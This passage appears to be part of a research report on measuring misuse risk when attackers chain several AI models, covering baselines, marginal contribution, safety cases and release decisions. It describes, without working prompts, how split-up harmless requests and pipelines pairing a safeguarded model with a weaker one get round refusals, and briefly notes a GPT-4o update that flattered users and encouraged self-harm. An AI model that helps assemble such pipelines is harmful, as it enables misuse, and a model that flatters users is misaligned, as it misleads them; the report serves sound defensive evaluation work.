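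A carefully chosen team of models can outperform the best single model. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) picked three models out of eleven by their accuracy and by how differently they erred, using separate data for the choice and the test. The teams averaged 75.5% on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, against 71.9% for three answers from the best single model. Taking the three most accurate models gave 74.7%, so choosing for different errors added less than a percentage point. The comparison with the single model somewhat favours the teams, because a trained program combined their answers, while only a majority vote combined the single model's.

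Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two varied agents can match sixteen identical ones. With voting, the two scored 67.7% and the sixteen 65.3%, but the second figure is an average over three different models. An attacker would use the best of the three, so this is evidence that mixing models beats using a typical one, but not that it beats using the strongest.

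Yang and colleagues give a reason to test large budgets. Repeated answers from one model become redundant, and in their experiments the benefit levelled off at around four agents. In one experiment, *Best-of-∞* (2025) estimates that the limit with unlimited samples is 90.0% for the best single model and 93.3% for the best weighted mixture.

In these comparisons with the best model, mixing models changed the score by about −7 to +4 points. A 39-point gain on tasks that one model refuses is far outside that range, but a 6-point gain is close enough to it that evaluators should check it against repeated sampling. This comparison is approximate because these systems give every model the same question, while a misuse pipeline gives different steps to different models.

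A person in the pipeline also counts as a member of the team, so a team can do better than the person alone but still worse than its best member. This often happened with the novices in the computer-based biology trial.

### Which version of the strongest model

The strongest model's score depends on whether evaluators test it as deployed, after a jailbreak effort that costs as much as the pipeline, or with its safeguards removed. This choice can turn a large gain from combining models into a loss, as it does on the biology questions from Brown and colleagues. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored up to 33% on these questions when it did every part of the decomposition itself. Brown and colleagues didn't test helpful-only versions of GPT-5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the last row below assumes that either would score 85%.

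| Version of the safeguarded model | Gain with GPT-5 | Gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 50.6 − 33 = 18 points | 65.6 − 33 = 33 points |
| After a jailbreak effort of equal cost | 50.6 − 33 = 18 points | 65.6 − 67.3 = −2 points |
| With safeguards removed (assumed 85%) | 50.6 − 85 = −34 points | 65.6 − 85 = −19 points |

In the first two rows for GPT-5, the strongest single model is Qwen, because the best jailbreak got only 18.7% from GPT-5.

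For a closed model, the best default baseline is a jailbreak attempt that uses the same resources as the pipeline. Someone able to run a pipeline can usually also copy a published jailbreak, so comparing the pipeline with plain requests would give it credit for getting past safeguards that an easier method also gets past. Scores for the model as deployed are still useful for estimating what an attacker who doesn't try jailbreaks could do.

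An attacker normally cannot get a helpful-only version of a closed model, so a negative number in the last row is not reassuring. It measures how much of the withheld ability the pipeline fails to recover. The performance gap recovered, used in the fine-tuning experiments, is based on the same idea. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can get a helpful-only version, which makes that version the right single-model baseline.

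### Sharing credit and deciding on a release

Once evaluators have established a gain, they may want to say how much of it comes from each model. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average of what a model adds when the models are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus can be added in two orders. This calculation assumes that v(∅), the value with neither model, is zero, because Jones and colleagues did not test web search alone.

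| Order | Llama adds | Opus adds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, then Opus | 3.3 | 39.4 |
| Opus, then Llama | 42.7 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 23.0 | 19.7 |

The two Shapley values add up to the pipeline's 42.7% success rate. The marginal contributions add up to 82.1 points, because removing Opus lowers the rate by 39.4 points and removing Llama lowers it by 42.7. This total is higher than the success rate because most of the success depends on both models and is counted twice.

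Shapley values are therefore useful for dividing something up, such as the cost of joint monitoring among several developers, but not for deciding whether to release a model. If Llama is already public and Anthropic is deciding whether to release Opus, the release will raise the attacker's success rate from 3.3% to 42.7%, an increase of 39.4 percentage points. Opus's Shapley value of 19.7 points understates that effect by half because half of the average comes from the order in which Opus is released first, which is no longer possible.

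The Shapley value can also overstate the effect. Suppose Claude 3 Sonnet, which reached 39.3% with Llama, is also available, and that all three models together do no better than Llama with Opus. The marginal contribution of Opus would fall to 42.7 − 39.3 = 3.4 points, less than its standard error of about 4. Its Shapley value would fall only to 7.7, because Opus is still added before Sonnet in some of the orders being averaged.

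Anthropic makes both Sonnet and Opus, so it should also calculate what happens without either. That figure is again 39.4 points.

Another argument for marginal contribution is that it takes less work to measure. It requires two values of v, one with the model and one without it. An exact Shapley calculation for eight models requires a value for each of the 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and the red team would have to look for the best strategy for each subset.

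### Substitution and removal tests

Marginal contribution measures how much a model matters, and further controls can help explain why. For example, judging by the single-model decomposition control, splitting the task accounts for only 1.3 percentage points of Llama 2 70B's rise from 2.0% to 42.7%.

In a substitution test, evaluators keep the pipeline and replace the safeguarded model with something easier to get. Llama lost 3.7 points when Haiku replaced Opus, with a 95% interval of about −4 to 12, so Haiku could be as useful as Opus or clearly worse. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish that two models are interchangeable. Evaluators should decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, say 5 points, and treat the models as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

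The most important substitute for the safeguarded model is the best open-weight model in helpful-only form. If it does the job as well, withholding the safeguarded model would not stop the attacker. Having Mixtral write programs for Llama to edit would have been the natural version of this test, but Jones and colleagues didn't do it. The comparison can matter a great deal. On the biology questions, Qwen2.5-72B alone (68%) beat the small Qwen model with GPT-5 (50.6%), so an attacker able to run the larger model would have no use for the pipeline built around the smaller one.

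Removal tests take out one role at a time. The hacking-script results allow such a test of the model that solved Mixtral's practice exercises.

| Who solved the exercises | Success |
|---|---|
| Opus | 21.5% |
| Mixtral | 8.5% |
| Nobody (single prompt) | 10.8% |

The exercises helped only when a better model solved them. Evaluators should also remove roles in pairs, because one role can make up for the loss of another. For example, if a pipeline has both a checker and a second solver, removing either one may change little, even though removing both makes the attack fail.

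A placebo can test whether the content of the second model's answers matters. The evaluator replaces those answers with similarly long answers to unrelated exercises. If the success rate stays the same, the gain comes from something else, such as a longer prompt that makes the weak model less likely to refuse.

*PACE* describes an experiment in which such a control changed the interpretation. Five agents, each holding part of the evidence, debated puzzles with four possible answers. They scored 18.2%, compared with an estimated 10.9% for agents that voted without communicating. But when the researcher replaced the messages with ones about different puzzles, the score was 24.8%. Neither score beat the 25% expected from guessing, so the lead over voting was not evidence that the agents had shared anything useful. The comparison is imperfect because the version with replaced messages used about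 50% more tokens than the real debate.

The weak model should also be one that doesn't refuse. Llama 2 13B refused 84% of editing requests, and its success rate with Opus was 4.0%. If it had done as well on the requests it refused as on the rest, that rate would have been 4.0 / 0.16 = 25%. This is a rough guess, since the refused requests may have been harder. A weak model's refusals can also inflate the gain from combining models, so evaluators should run a helpful-only version both alone and in the pipeline.

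### Biases in the comparison

**Unequal effort.** A red team that expects pipelines to work will probably spend more time improving them, so the pipeline and the single model need equal tuning effort, as with agents. *PACE* requires a claim of a gain to use a single-model baseline with at least as many resources as the pipeline, and a claim of no gain to use a baseline with no more. Mixtral's 6-point gain fails this rule even before considering the statistics, because the pipeline made two calls and the single prompt used only one. Evaluators can apply the same rule to staff time. They should also plot success on fresh tasks against hours spent for both sides, since a single-model curve that is still rising at the end means the comparison stopped too early.

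Comparing the best pipeline with the best single model favours the pipelines, because there are usually far more of them and so more chances of a lucky score. Suppose a team tests 27 pipelines and 3 single models on 50 tasks each, and all have a true success rate of 30%. If their errors are independent, the best pipeline will score about 43% on average and the best single model about 35%. The team would report a gain of 7 or 8 points even though combining the models had no effect.

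Scoring both winners on held-out tasks removes this bias. If tasks are scarce, evaluators can split them into halves, choose on the first half and score on the second, then swap the halves and average the results. This uses every task for scoring, but never to score a pipeline or model that was chosen with it. If the two halves produce different winners, the average describes the selection method rather than one particular pipeline.

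Brown and colleagues kept only questions that a small Qwen model got wrong in at least four of five runs, then used the same model as the attacker's own. Such filtering makes the weak model look worse than it is. Of the questions that the model answers correctly half the time, about 19% would pass the filter by bad luck. On those, it would have scored only 17% in the screening runs but would score 50% on new runs. An evaluator who used the screening runs as the baseline would overstate the gain on these questions by 33 points.

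Evaluators should therefore run the weak model again on the questions that remain after filtering. Filtering with one weak model and testing with another of similar ability is better still, because a model's particular gaps in knowledge persist across runs. With either method, the remaining questions are still not typical. About 1% of the candidates remained in this case, so an 18-point gain on them would add only about 0.2 points across all the candidates if combination did nothing for the rest. That average may understate the danger if the hard questions are what stop real attackers, so evaluators should report both the filtered result and the gain on a random sample of unfiltered tasks.

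### What to report

The table below lists the minimum information readers need to judge a claim about combination. The last column gives this information for the experiment on vulnerable code that combined Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus. Several entries are missing, even though this is one of the better-controlled experiments.

| Item | What to report | Llama 2 70B with Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | v(∅) for the same attacker and budget | No data |
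| Each model alone | The better of the whole and split task | Llama 3.3%, Opus 0% |
| Safeguarded model after jailbreaks | Best result at the pipeline's cost | No systematic test |
| Helpful-only versions | Score for every component where one exists | No data |
| Each model in turn | Share of tasks that at least one model solved | 3.3% |
| Pipeline | Success rate on held-out tasks | 42.7%, without a held-out set |
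| Composition gain | Difference with a 95% interval, paired by task | 39.4 points (33 to 45, unpaired) |
| Marginal contribution | With and without the tested model, and all of its developer's models | Opus 39.4 points, or 3.4 if Sonnet is available |
| Open-weight substitute | Same pipeline with the best open-weight model in the safeguarded model's role | No data |
| Removal of roles | Success without each role, and without likely pairs | 3.3% with Llama in both roles |
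| Cost per attempt | Calls, tokens, money and human time for each condition | Two calls, against one for a single prompt |
| Search effort | Versions tried and hours spent on each side | No hours given |
| Task selection | Number of candidates, every filter, and the share kept | 300 cases, no weak-model filter described |

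## Using pipeline results in release decisions and safety cases

To decide whether to release its model, a developer has to relate the pipeline's measured success rate to a level of risk, compare that risk with a limit, and say what would change the decision later. A safety case sets out this reasoning claim by claim, which makes it easier to find the steps that fail when an attacker has several models.

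### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The assistant's developer argues that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold T, such as an expected number of deaths per year. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

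The evidence starts with the red team's curves, which relate time spent evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer adds a separate team's estimate of the time added by account bans and combines the curves into E(r), the time it takes to get r harmful requests past the safeguards.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a safeguarded one. In each case:

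risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long an attacker works, so the average covers every length of time attackers are willing to spend. Experts supply most of these estimates. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

In this calculation, safeguards only delay the attacker. Suppose an assistant without safeguards answers 10 harmful requests a day, and 300 answers give a novice a 10% chance of success. The novice needs 30 days to get those answers, or 90 if evading safeguards takes another 60. If half of all attackers would spend 30 days but only 5% would spend 90, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 300 answers by 90%.

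To get from these estimates to the conclusion, the developer has to establish that the assistant raises risk only through the pathway studied, that the red team is more capable than the novices, and that the test requests represent the ones attackers would make. The developer also commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of finding that risk is heading for T.

The month is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues check it with a simulation in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Attempts take so long that the risk crosses the threshold only three months later, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time.

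### Where other models enter the argument

In the estimate of existing risk, "no assistant" means that the attacker lacks this assistant but still has every other model. Experts therefore have to estimate what novices can already do with the best existing pipelines, and update the estimate as new models come out.

The red team's resources are less of a problem, because Clymer and colleagues let the team use other AI models and break requests into parts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a simpler inference that outsiders can't cause real harm with a model if the developer's own team can't cause simulated harm with it. The paper calls this naive because an outsider may put in much more effort. Another reason to doubt the inference is that an outsider may have models the team did not use.

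The scoring rule is a bigger problem because it leaves out much of what a red team could learn from using other models. Team members submit parts of the assistant's own output, and a grader scores their helpfulness from 0 to 1 relative to an unguarded answer. If a second model turns the assistant's harmless answers into a harmful product, as Llama 2 70B did with Claude 3 Opus's programs, the assistant's output can still score close to 0.

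The uplift calculation turns this low score into a long delay. It assumes that novices would send a safeguarded assistant the same requests in the same order as an unguarded one, and would only spend longer evading the safeguards. An attacker with a pipeline sends different requests and may not need to evade the safeguards at all. Suppose that in the example above, splitting the project and assembling the results takes 15 days and leads to the same 10% chance of success. The attacker needs 45 days instead of 90. If 35% of attackers would spend 45 days, the safeguards cut the number who reach that 10% chance by only 30%.

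The time added for account bans may be too high for the same reason. When harmless requests are spread over several companies' services, each company has less cause to ban anyone.

### Rewriting the claims

A developer can keep the structure of the safety case but has to change the claims that assume an attacker with one model.

| Claim in the example | How a pipeline undermines it | Version for a multi-model test |
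|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not raise risk above T | The claim leaves open which other models attackers have | Adding the assistant to a portfolio with a stated date does not raise risk above T |
| The assistant raises risk only through the pathway studied | A test of the assistant alone can miss pathways that need a second model | Adding the assistant to the portfolio does not open another serious pathway |
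| The test requests represent those that attackers would make | Attackers may send only harmless requests | The final tasks represent attackers' projects, and the red team may send any request |
| The red team is more capable than the attackers | Someone who is good at jailbreaks may be bad at building pipelines | The red team includes skilled pipeline builders and has the whole portfolio |
| Safeguards delay each attempt by the measured evasion time | Harmless requests may need no evasion | The developer measures success on the final task, with safeguards on and off |
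| The developer can correct the deployment within a month | Another company's release can raise the risk, and attackers keep any model they have already trained | The developer can notice such a release, retest and restrict access before risk passes T, allowing for what attackers keep |

Measuring success on the final task takes more work than grading individual answers, because each attempt covers a whole project. The developer should also keep the old cost curves. Some attackers will use only one model, and the curves help the developer tell whether a pipeline succeeds because of harmful answers that got past the safeguards or because of harmless answers.

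The simulated jailbreak needs a similar change. Clymer and colleagues assume that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like the unguarded version. In a multi-model safety case, the worst case is the unguarded assistant combined with everything else in the portfolio.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer has a new safeguarded model, the candidate, and will release it only if doing so raises attackers' success rate by less than 5 percentage points. With invented numbers and a fixed budget, the red team finds:

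| What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The candidate alone, with safeguards | 2% |
| The existing portfolio | 20% |
| The existing portfolio and the safeguarded candidate | 32% |
| The existing portfolio and the unguarded candidate | 55% |

The candidate passes a single-model test, since an attacker who succeeds 2% of the time can't have gained more than 2 points, but it fails the pipeline test because it raises the success rate from 20% to 32%, a marginal contribution of 12 points.

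Without the safeguards, the candidate would add 55 − 20 = 35 points. The safeguards remove 23 of those points, or about two thirds. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure and still exceed its own limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to remove more than 30 of the 35 points, or about 86%.

Better refusals might not be enough. The red team can check by repeating the test with every openly harmful request blocked. If the candidate model still adds 10 points, most of its contribution comes from answering harmless requests, and the developer needs a safeguard that applies to those requests or to the people who send them.

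Sample size also matters. If each rate comes from 300 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point increase runs from about 5 to 19 points. With 100 attempts each, it would run from about 0 to 24. A developer could then report that the increase was not statistically significant, but that would be a poor reason to release the model.

To rely on the limit, a developer has to show that the increase is below 5 points, so the upper end of the interval should be below 5. If the true increase is 2 points, from 20% to 22%, the developer needs about 2,300 attempts with the candidate and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 95% interval. Running the same tasks under both conditions would reduce the number. Long agent tasks may still be too expensive to run that often. The safety case then has to rely partly on measures of partial progress and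 expert judgement, and the developer should say so in it.

The limit should also depend on how severe the harm is. If attackers make 10 attempts a year and the test rates carry over to real attempts, a 12-point increase in the success rate means 1.2 more successes a year. That could be tolerable if each success defaces a website, but not if it causes a pandemic.

A better pipeline may also attract more attackers, but the example safety case assumes a fixed number of attempts. If attempts rise from 10 to 15 a year, successes rise from 2 (10 × 0.20) to 4.8 (15 × 0.32). That is an increase of 2.8, compared with 1.2 if attempts stay at 10.

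### The dispute over marginal risk

The 5-point limit is based on the assumption that a release should be judged only by the risk it adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for measuring risk this way. They define marginal risk as how much open-weight models increase misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. They looked at studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most of the studies did not clearly measure marginal risk.

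*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method for assessing the risk that a release adds. The analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk, assesses the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. The same steps apply to pipelines, provided the analyst treats existing models as possible partners for the new model as well as alternatives to it.

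The case for considering marginal risk is strong, because if attackers would do equally well without a model, blocking its release deprives honest users of it and protects nobody. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that attention to marginal risk helps keep interventions proportionate. It also warns that a company or regulator first needs a stable limit on tolerable risk, because many small increases can add up to an unacceptable one.

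In the example, suppose five developers each release a model that adds 4 points.

| After release | Success rate | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | – |
| 1 | 24% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 28% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 32% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 36% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 40% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every release stays within the 5-point limit, yet after the last one attackers succeed twice as often as they did before the first. A single developer could also stay within the limit by dividing one large improvement into five small releases. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes both objections, and notes that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk every month, the total risk rises by 10% a month.

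A commenter on the post replies that an extra developer may add very little risk. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of causing disaster. The overall risk is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The third adds less than 3 percentage points because the other two would probably cause the disaster anyway. This example treats developers as substitutes, but when attackers combine models, the existing models can increase the risk that a new one adds.

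Pipeline results matter most when a company uses a competitor's weak safeguards to justify weakening its own. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list three conditions that must hold if weakening them is not to increase misuse: attackers know about the competitor's model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using both models. They judge the last condition unlikely to hold, citing the experiments by Jones and colleagues. If two models each give an attacker a 15% success rate but the pair gives 30%, the second company has doubled the rate by weakening its safeguards to match the first company's.

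Williams and colleagues compare the companies' position to a case in which a worker was exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have become ill without exposure in its mine, but some courts would still hold all five operators liable. Two AI developers whose models can replace each other in a pipeline could make the same excuse.

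One reply to the critics is to measure risk from a fixed date. Developers currently choose between a static historical standard and marginal risk, according to the *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models. If the date were set before the first release in the table, the fifth developer would have to report an increase of 20 points as well as its own 4.

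Measuring from a fixed date only shows the accumulation, so the total also needs a limit. A limit of 10 points would allow the first two releases and block the third.

But the first developers to release would use up the allowance, so everyone would have a reason to hurry. The third developer might be blocked even if its model were safer and more useful than either of the first two. Blocking it would also prevent only 4 of the 12 points. If the total is too high, the developers of the earlier models may have to strengthen their safeguards too. A regulator or an agreement among companies could require that, but one developer can't.

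Evaluators therefore need the marginal contribution to estimate what one release would change, and the total since a fixed date to judge whether a series of release decisions has gone too far. The total can also fall, since defenders patch software and screen orders for dangerous materials, so evaluators should run the old pipelines against current defences instead of assuming that the original 20% still holds.

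The pipeline test estimates what will happen if a developer releases its model, and that depends partly on other people's models. A developer might object that the test blames it for somebody else's unguarded model, but the result doesn't imply that the developer is at fault.

### Open-weight releases

A developer can withdraw a closed model it has misjudged, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

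Attackers can also combine an open-weight model with models released after it. Suppose an open-weight model adds 3 points to attackers' success today but would add 9 when combined with a safeguarded model due in six months. The developer of a closed model with the same figures could release it and restrict it later if necessary. The developer of the open-weight model can't recall the weights, so it has to factor the 9 points into its decision before release.

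In the chemistry experiment, the same open-weight model learned more from a newer safeguarded teacher. To anticipate this, evaluators could pair an open-weight candidate with the strongest unreleased safeguarded model that any developer will lend them. The candidate's marginal contribution to risk shrinks once someone releases a better open-weight model.

OpenAI's release test for gpt-oss was unusually thorough in covering what attackers could do to the model. Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight than in earlier releases to the change in harm relative to existing technology, because so little can be done after an open-weight release. They used a helpful-only o3 as the upper bound for closed models, which is reasonable for o3 working alone. But a pipeline that combines two models with different strengths could outperform either model alone, even without safeguards, so a multi-model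 test also has to pair the trained open-weight model with closed ones.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out a more general procedure. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases open-weight models and so has an interest in where the lines fall. It sorts models into three zones:

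| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the weights, if the risk is acceptable even after malicious retraining |
| Yellow | Release in stages or to approved users, or offer the model only as a service while assessing the weights |
| Red | Suspend the release |

The framework treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. It also acknowledges that small increases in risk compound over successive releases, and calls for developers to review whether the threshold should move.

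Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through a paid service, and finally it published the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) had earlier recommended much the same sequence. The months before the weights are published are a good time for pipeline tests, because the developer can still reconsider the release.

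Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below that level. This part of the framework fits pipelines badly, because a weak open-weight model can do the steps that a strong safeguarded model refuses. The lighter checks should therefore include at least one test that pairs the open-weight model with a strong safeguarded one.

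Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems without sending private data to a company. Outside researchers can also test these models more thoroughly. A pipeline test measures only the attackers' gain, so the developer has to weigh these benefits separately.

### Company frameworks and official guidance

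Williams and colleagues collected the provisions on competitors' models from six companies' safety frameworks as of October 2025. The provisions mostly concern what other models can replace, so they illustrate how such wording would apply to models that attackers combine.

| Company and version | Provision | Consequence for a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition would be small | The addition may be large if attackers use both models |
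| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards in such a case, but only if overall risk does not rise meaningfully | A pipeline test could provide the evidence for or against |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust its security levels if similar public models have weaker security | Similar scores do not establish that the models add nothing together |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the threat would not occur without it | Neither of two interchangeable models would reach the threshold |
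| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers uplift over available tools, including open-weight models | Fits a marginal-contribution test |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers uplift over public research and existing tools | Fits such a test if existing tools include AI models |

As conditions, Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, and OpenAI said it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. None of the provisions quoted in the brief requires testing two companies' models together, although a developer could do so under its general duty to assess risk.

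Companies revise their safety frameworks, sometimes without saying so. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later versions. Under one version of xAI's framework, a system was acceptable if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, while a later version refers to acceptance criteria for each identified risk. A safety case should therefore cite the exact version of the framework it is meant to satisfy.

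The wording of thresholds also leaves room for judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that all current thresholds of this kind concern uplift over other resources and describe that uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". A developer could call an uplift of 12 points insignificant after seeing the result. Before the test begins, it should set the number that counts as significant and list the models that count as other resources.

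Of these texts, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest to law, because it sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects its capabilities or risks. This rule could cover a company that trains an open-weight model on another model's answers, but it applies less clearly to a pipeline that leaves both models unmodified.

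Williams and colleagues find the EU rules ambiguous on marginal risk. The Code seems to let companies compare a model with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. It is less clear whether they may do the same for safeguards against misuse.

NIST's draft guideline includes advice to compare a new model with existing ones. A developer can follow this advice while treating the existing models only as alternatives to its own, so it should add a condition in which attackers have both. The five-step process behind the example safety case comes from the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, and runs from defining the attacker and the harm to writing the final argument. Clymer and colleagues drew on those principles when they designed their red team, which could use other AI models. The same process can cover pipelines if the developer specifies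 them when defining the attacker in the first step.

### What a developer can do after a failed test

A candidate that adds 12 points against a limit of 5 needs some further protection, and each option misses some attackers.

| Response | What it can prevent | What it misses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring each account | A suspicious series of requests from one user | Requests spread over other accounts or companies | False alarms and less privacy |
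| Identity checks | New accounts after a ban, and bulk collection of answers | Stolen accounts and keys | Delay, and exclusion of people without the right documents |
| Staged access | Early use by people the developer hasn't vetted | Misuse by vetted users or through their accounts | A wait for everyone outside the first group |
| Sharing signals between providers | One attacker spread over several services | Models on private computers | One company's mistake can follow a user elsewhere |
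| Delay | All outside use of the candidate for a time | Equivalent models from other developers | Nobody gets the benefits during that time |

Monitoring is attractive because it leaves most requests alone, but attackers are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can flag far more honest users than attackers. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers. A monitor that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users. The provider could not justify banning them all. A monitor therefore works best together with other responses, such as asking flagged users for identification or having staff review the most serious cases.

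Companies can share signals to address the weakness most specific to pipelines, which is that no company sees the whole project. Tse and colleagues recommend shared early-warning and incident-response systems, and suggest treating abuse of closed models as a clue to what people may be doing privately with open-weight ones. To limit the harm to privacy, providers could share identifiers for banned accounts and descriptions of methods, but disclose users' conversations only when there is strong evidence of a serious crime. An identifier alone should prompt only a review, since the company that banned the account may have been wrong.

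For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to move to the platforms that distribute and run them. This would help with large models that few attackers can run at home, but it can't affect copies that people already have.

The value of delaying a release depends on how soon other developers release equivalent models. With 10 attempts a year, holding back the candidate for six months would prevent an expected 10 × 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.6 successes. If another company released an equivalent model after two months, the figure would drop to 0.2. A delay is easier to justify if the developer has a specific use for the time, such as giving defenders early access or fixing the software flaws that the red team used.

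The most direct response is to refuse the harmless requests that help the pipeline, but this usually sacrifices the most legitimate use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly argues that removing a dangerous capability from a model altogether may damage useful work too much to be practical. The developer should measure this loss alongside the safety gain. For example, a narrow filter might block 3% of legitimate chemistry requests and lower the candidate's contribution from 12 points to 8, while a broad filter might block 40% and lower it to 4.

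Only the broad filter meets the limit. But if 90% of the legitimate requests it blocks come from people whose profession the developer can verify, the developer can exempt those people and reduce the loss of legitimate requests from 40% to 4%. The red team then has to repeat the test with a verified account that is stolen or used dishonestly, because the exemption gives attackers a reason to get one.

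### Who should test and what to publish

A single developer is poorly suited to running the whole test. It can use its competitors' public services but not their helpful-only models or internal monitors, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about one another's safeguards to compare them reliably. The developer also has an incentive to pair its own model with weak ones. Companies have occasionally evaluated one another's models, which helps somewhat, but two competitors may both want a reassuring result.

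A government institute or an independent laboratory could do better, because several developers could give it confidential access to unreleased and helpful-only models, and it could keep one set of secret tasks and one portfolio for all of them. The red team should have no financial interest in a release, as Clymer and colleagues also require.

A central tester could also find problems that no developer could find alone. Suppose two companies plan to release models in the same month. Each model alone adds 4 points to the existing portfolio, so each passes its company's test. If the two together add 12, only a tester with access to both would know before the release. The tester would need some authority, or the companies' prior agreement, to decide which company should delay its release or what both should change.

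The public report can include the date of the portfolio, the budget, the success rates with their uncertainty, the limit, and the decision. It should leave out the prompts, the ways of splitting harmful tasks, and any models trained during the test. Wallace and colleagues similarly published only a high-level account of their training method and withheld the retrained models.

Whether to name the best pairing is a harder choice, because attackers would learn where to start. The evaluator could identify the models only by type in public and give the full result to the affected companies and the regulator. Outsiders then couldn't check the most important comparison, so an independent reviewer should see the complete record and publish an opinion on whether it supports the release decision.

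### When to retest

Suppose the developer strengthens its safeguards and releases the candidate, which raises attackers' success rate from 20% to 24%, a marginal contribution of 4 points. Three months later, another company releases a better open-weight model. Attackers now succeed 26% of the time without the candidate and 35% with it. The candidate's marginal contribution has risen to 9 points, although its developer has not changed it.

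If the developer withdrew the candidate, the rate would fall by only 9 points, to 26%, because the developer can't recall the other company's model. The developer still has good reason to act, since 9 points is above its limit.

The safety case should list the events that require a new test:

- another developer releases a model that does better on the pipeline's hardest subtasks, or a cheaper one that does about as well
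- someone publishes a new scaffold or tool, since *Deployment Corrections* (2023) notes that these can improve a model after its release
- the developer changes the model's training, tools, safeguards or form of release
- a jailbreak defeats the safeguards of any important model in the portfolio
- a threat report describes a kind of pipeline that the red team has not tried
- the result reaches an expiry date set in advance

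Tse and colleagues recommend retesting only the parts that a change affects, which keeps the work manageable. After a new open-weight release, for example, the red team could put the new model into the best existing pipelines and run a small set of tasks. It would repeat the full test only if the success rate rose by more than a margin set beforehand.

The developer needs time to retest and correct any problem before the risk passes the threshold. If a full test takes six weeks, a correction takes four, and the risk could pass the threshold eight weeks after a new model comes out, a developer that waits for the full result will finish the correction two weeks late. It could instead impose temporary restrictions based on the short test and lift them if the full test shows they aren't needed. In the example safety case, a novice's attempt takes weeks or months, which leaves time for this. Automated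 cyberattacks can do damage within hours, so the developer would need to test likely new partner models before they become public.
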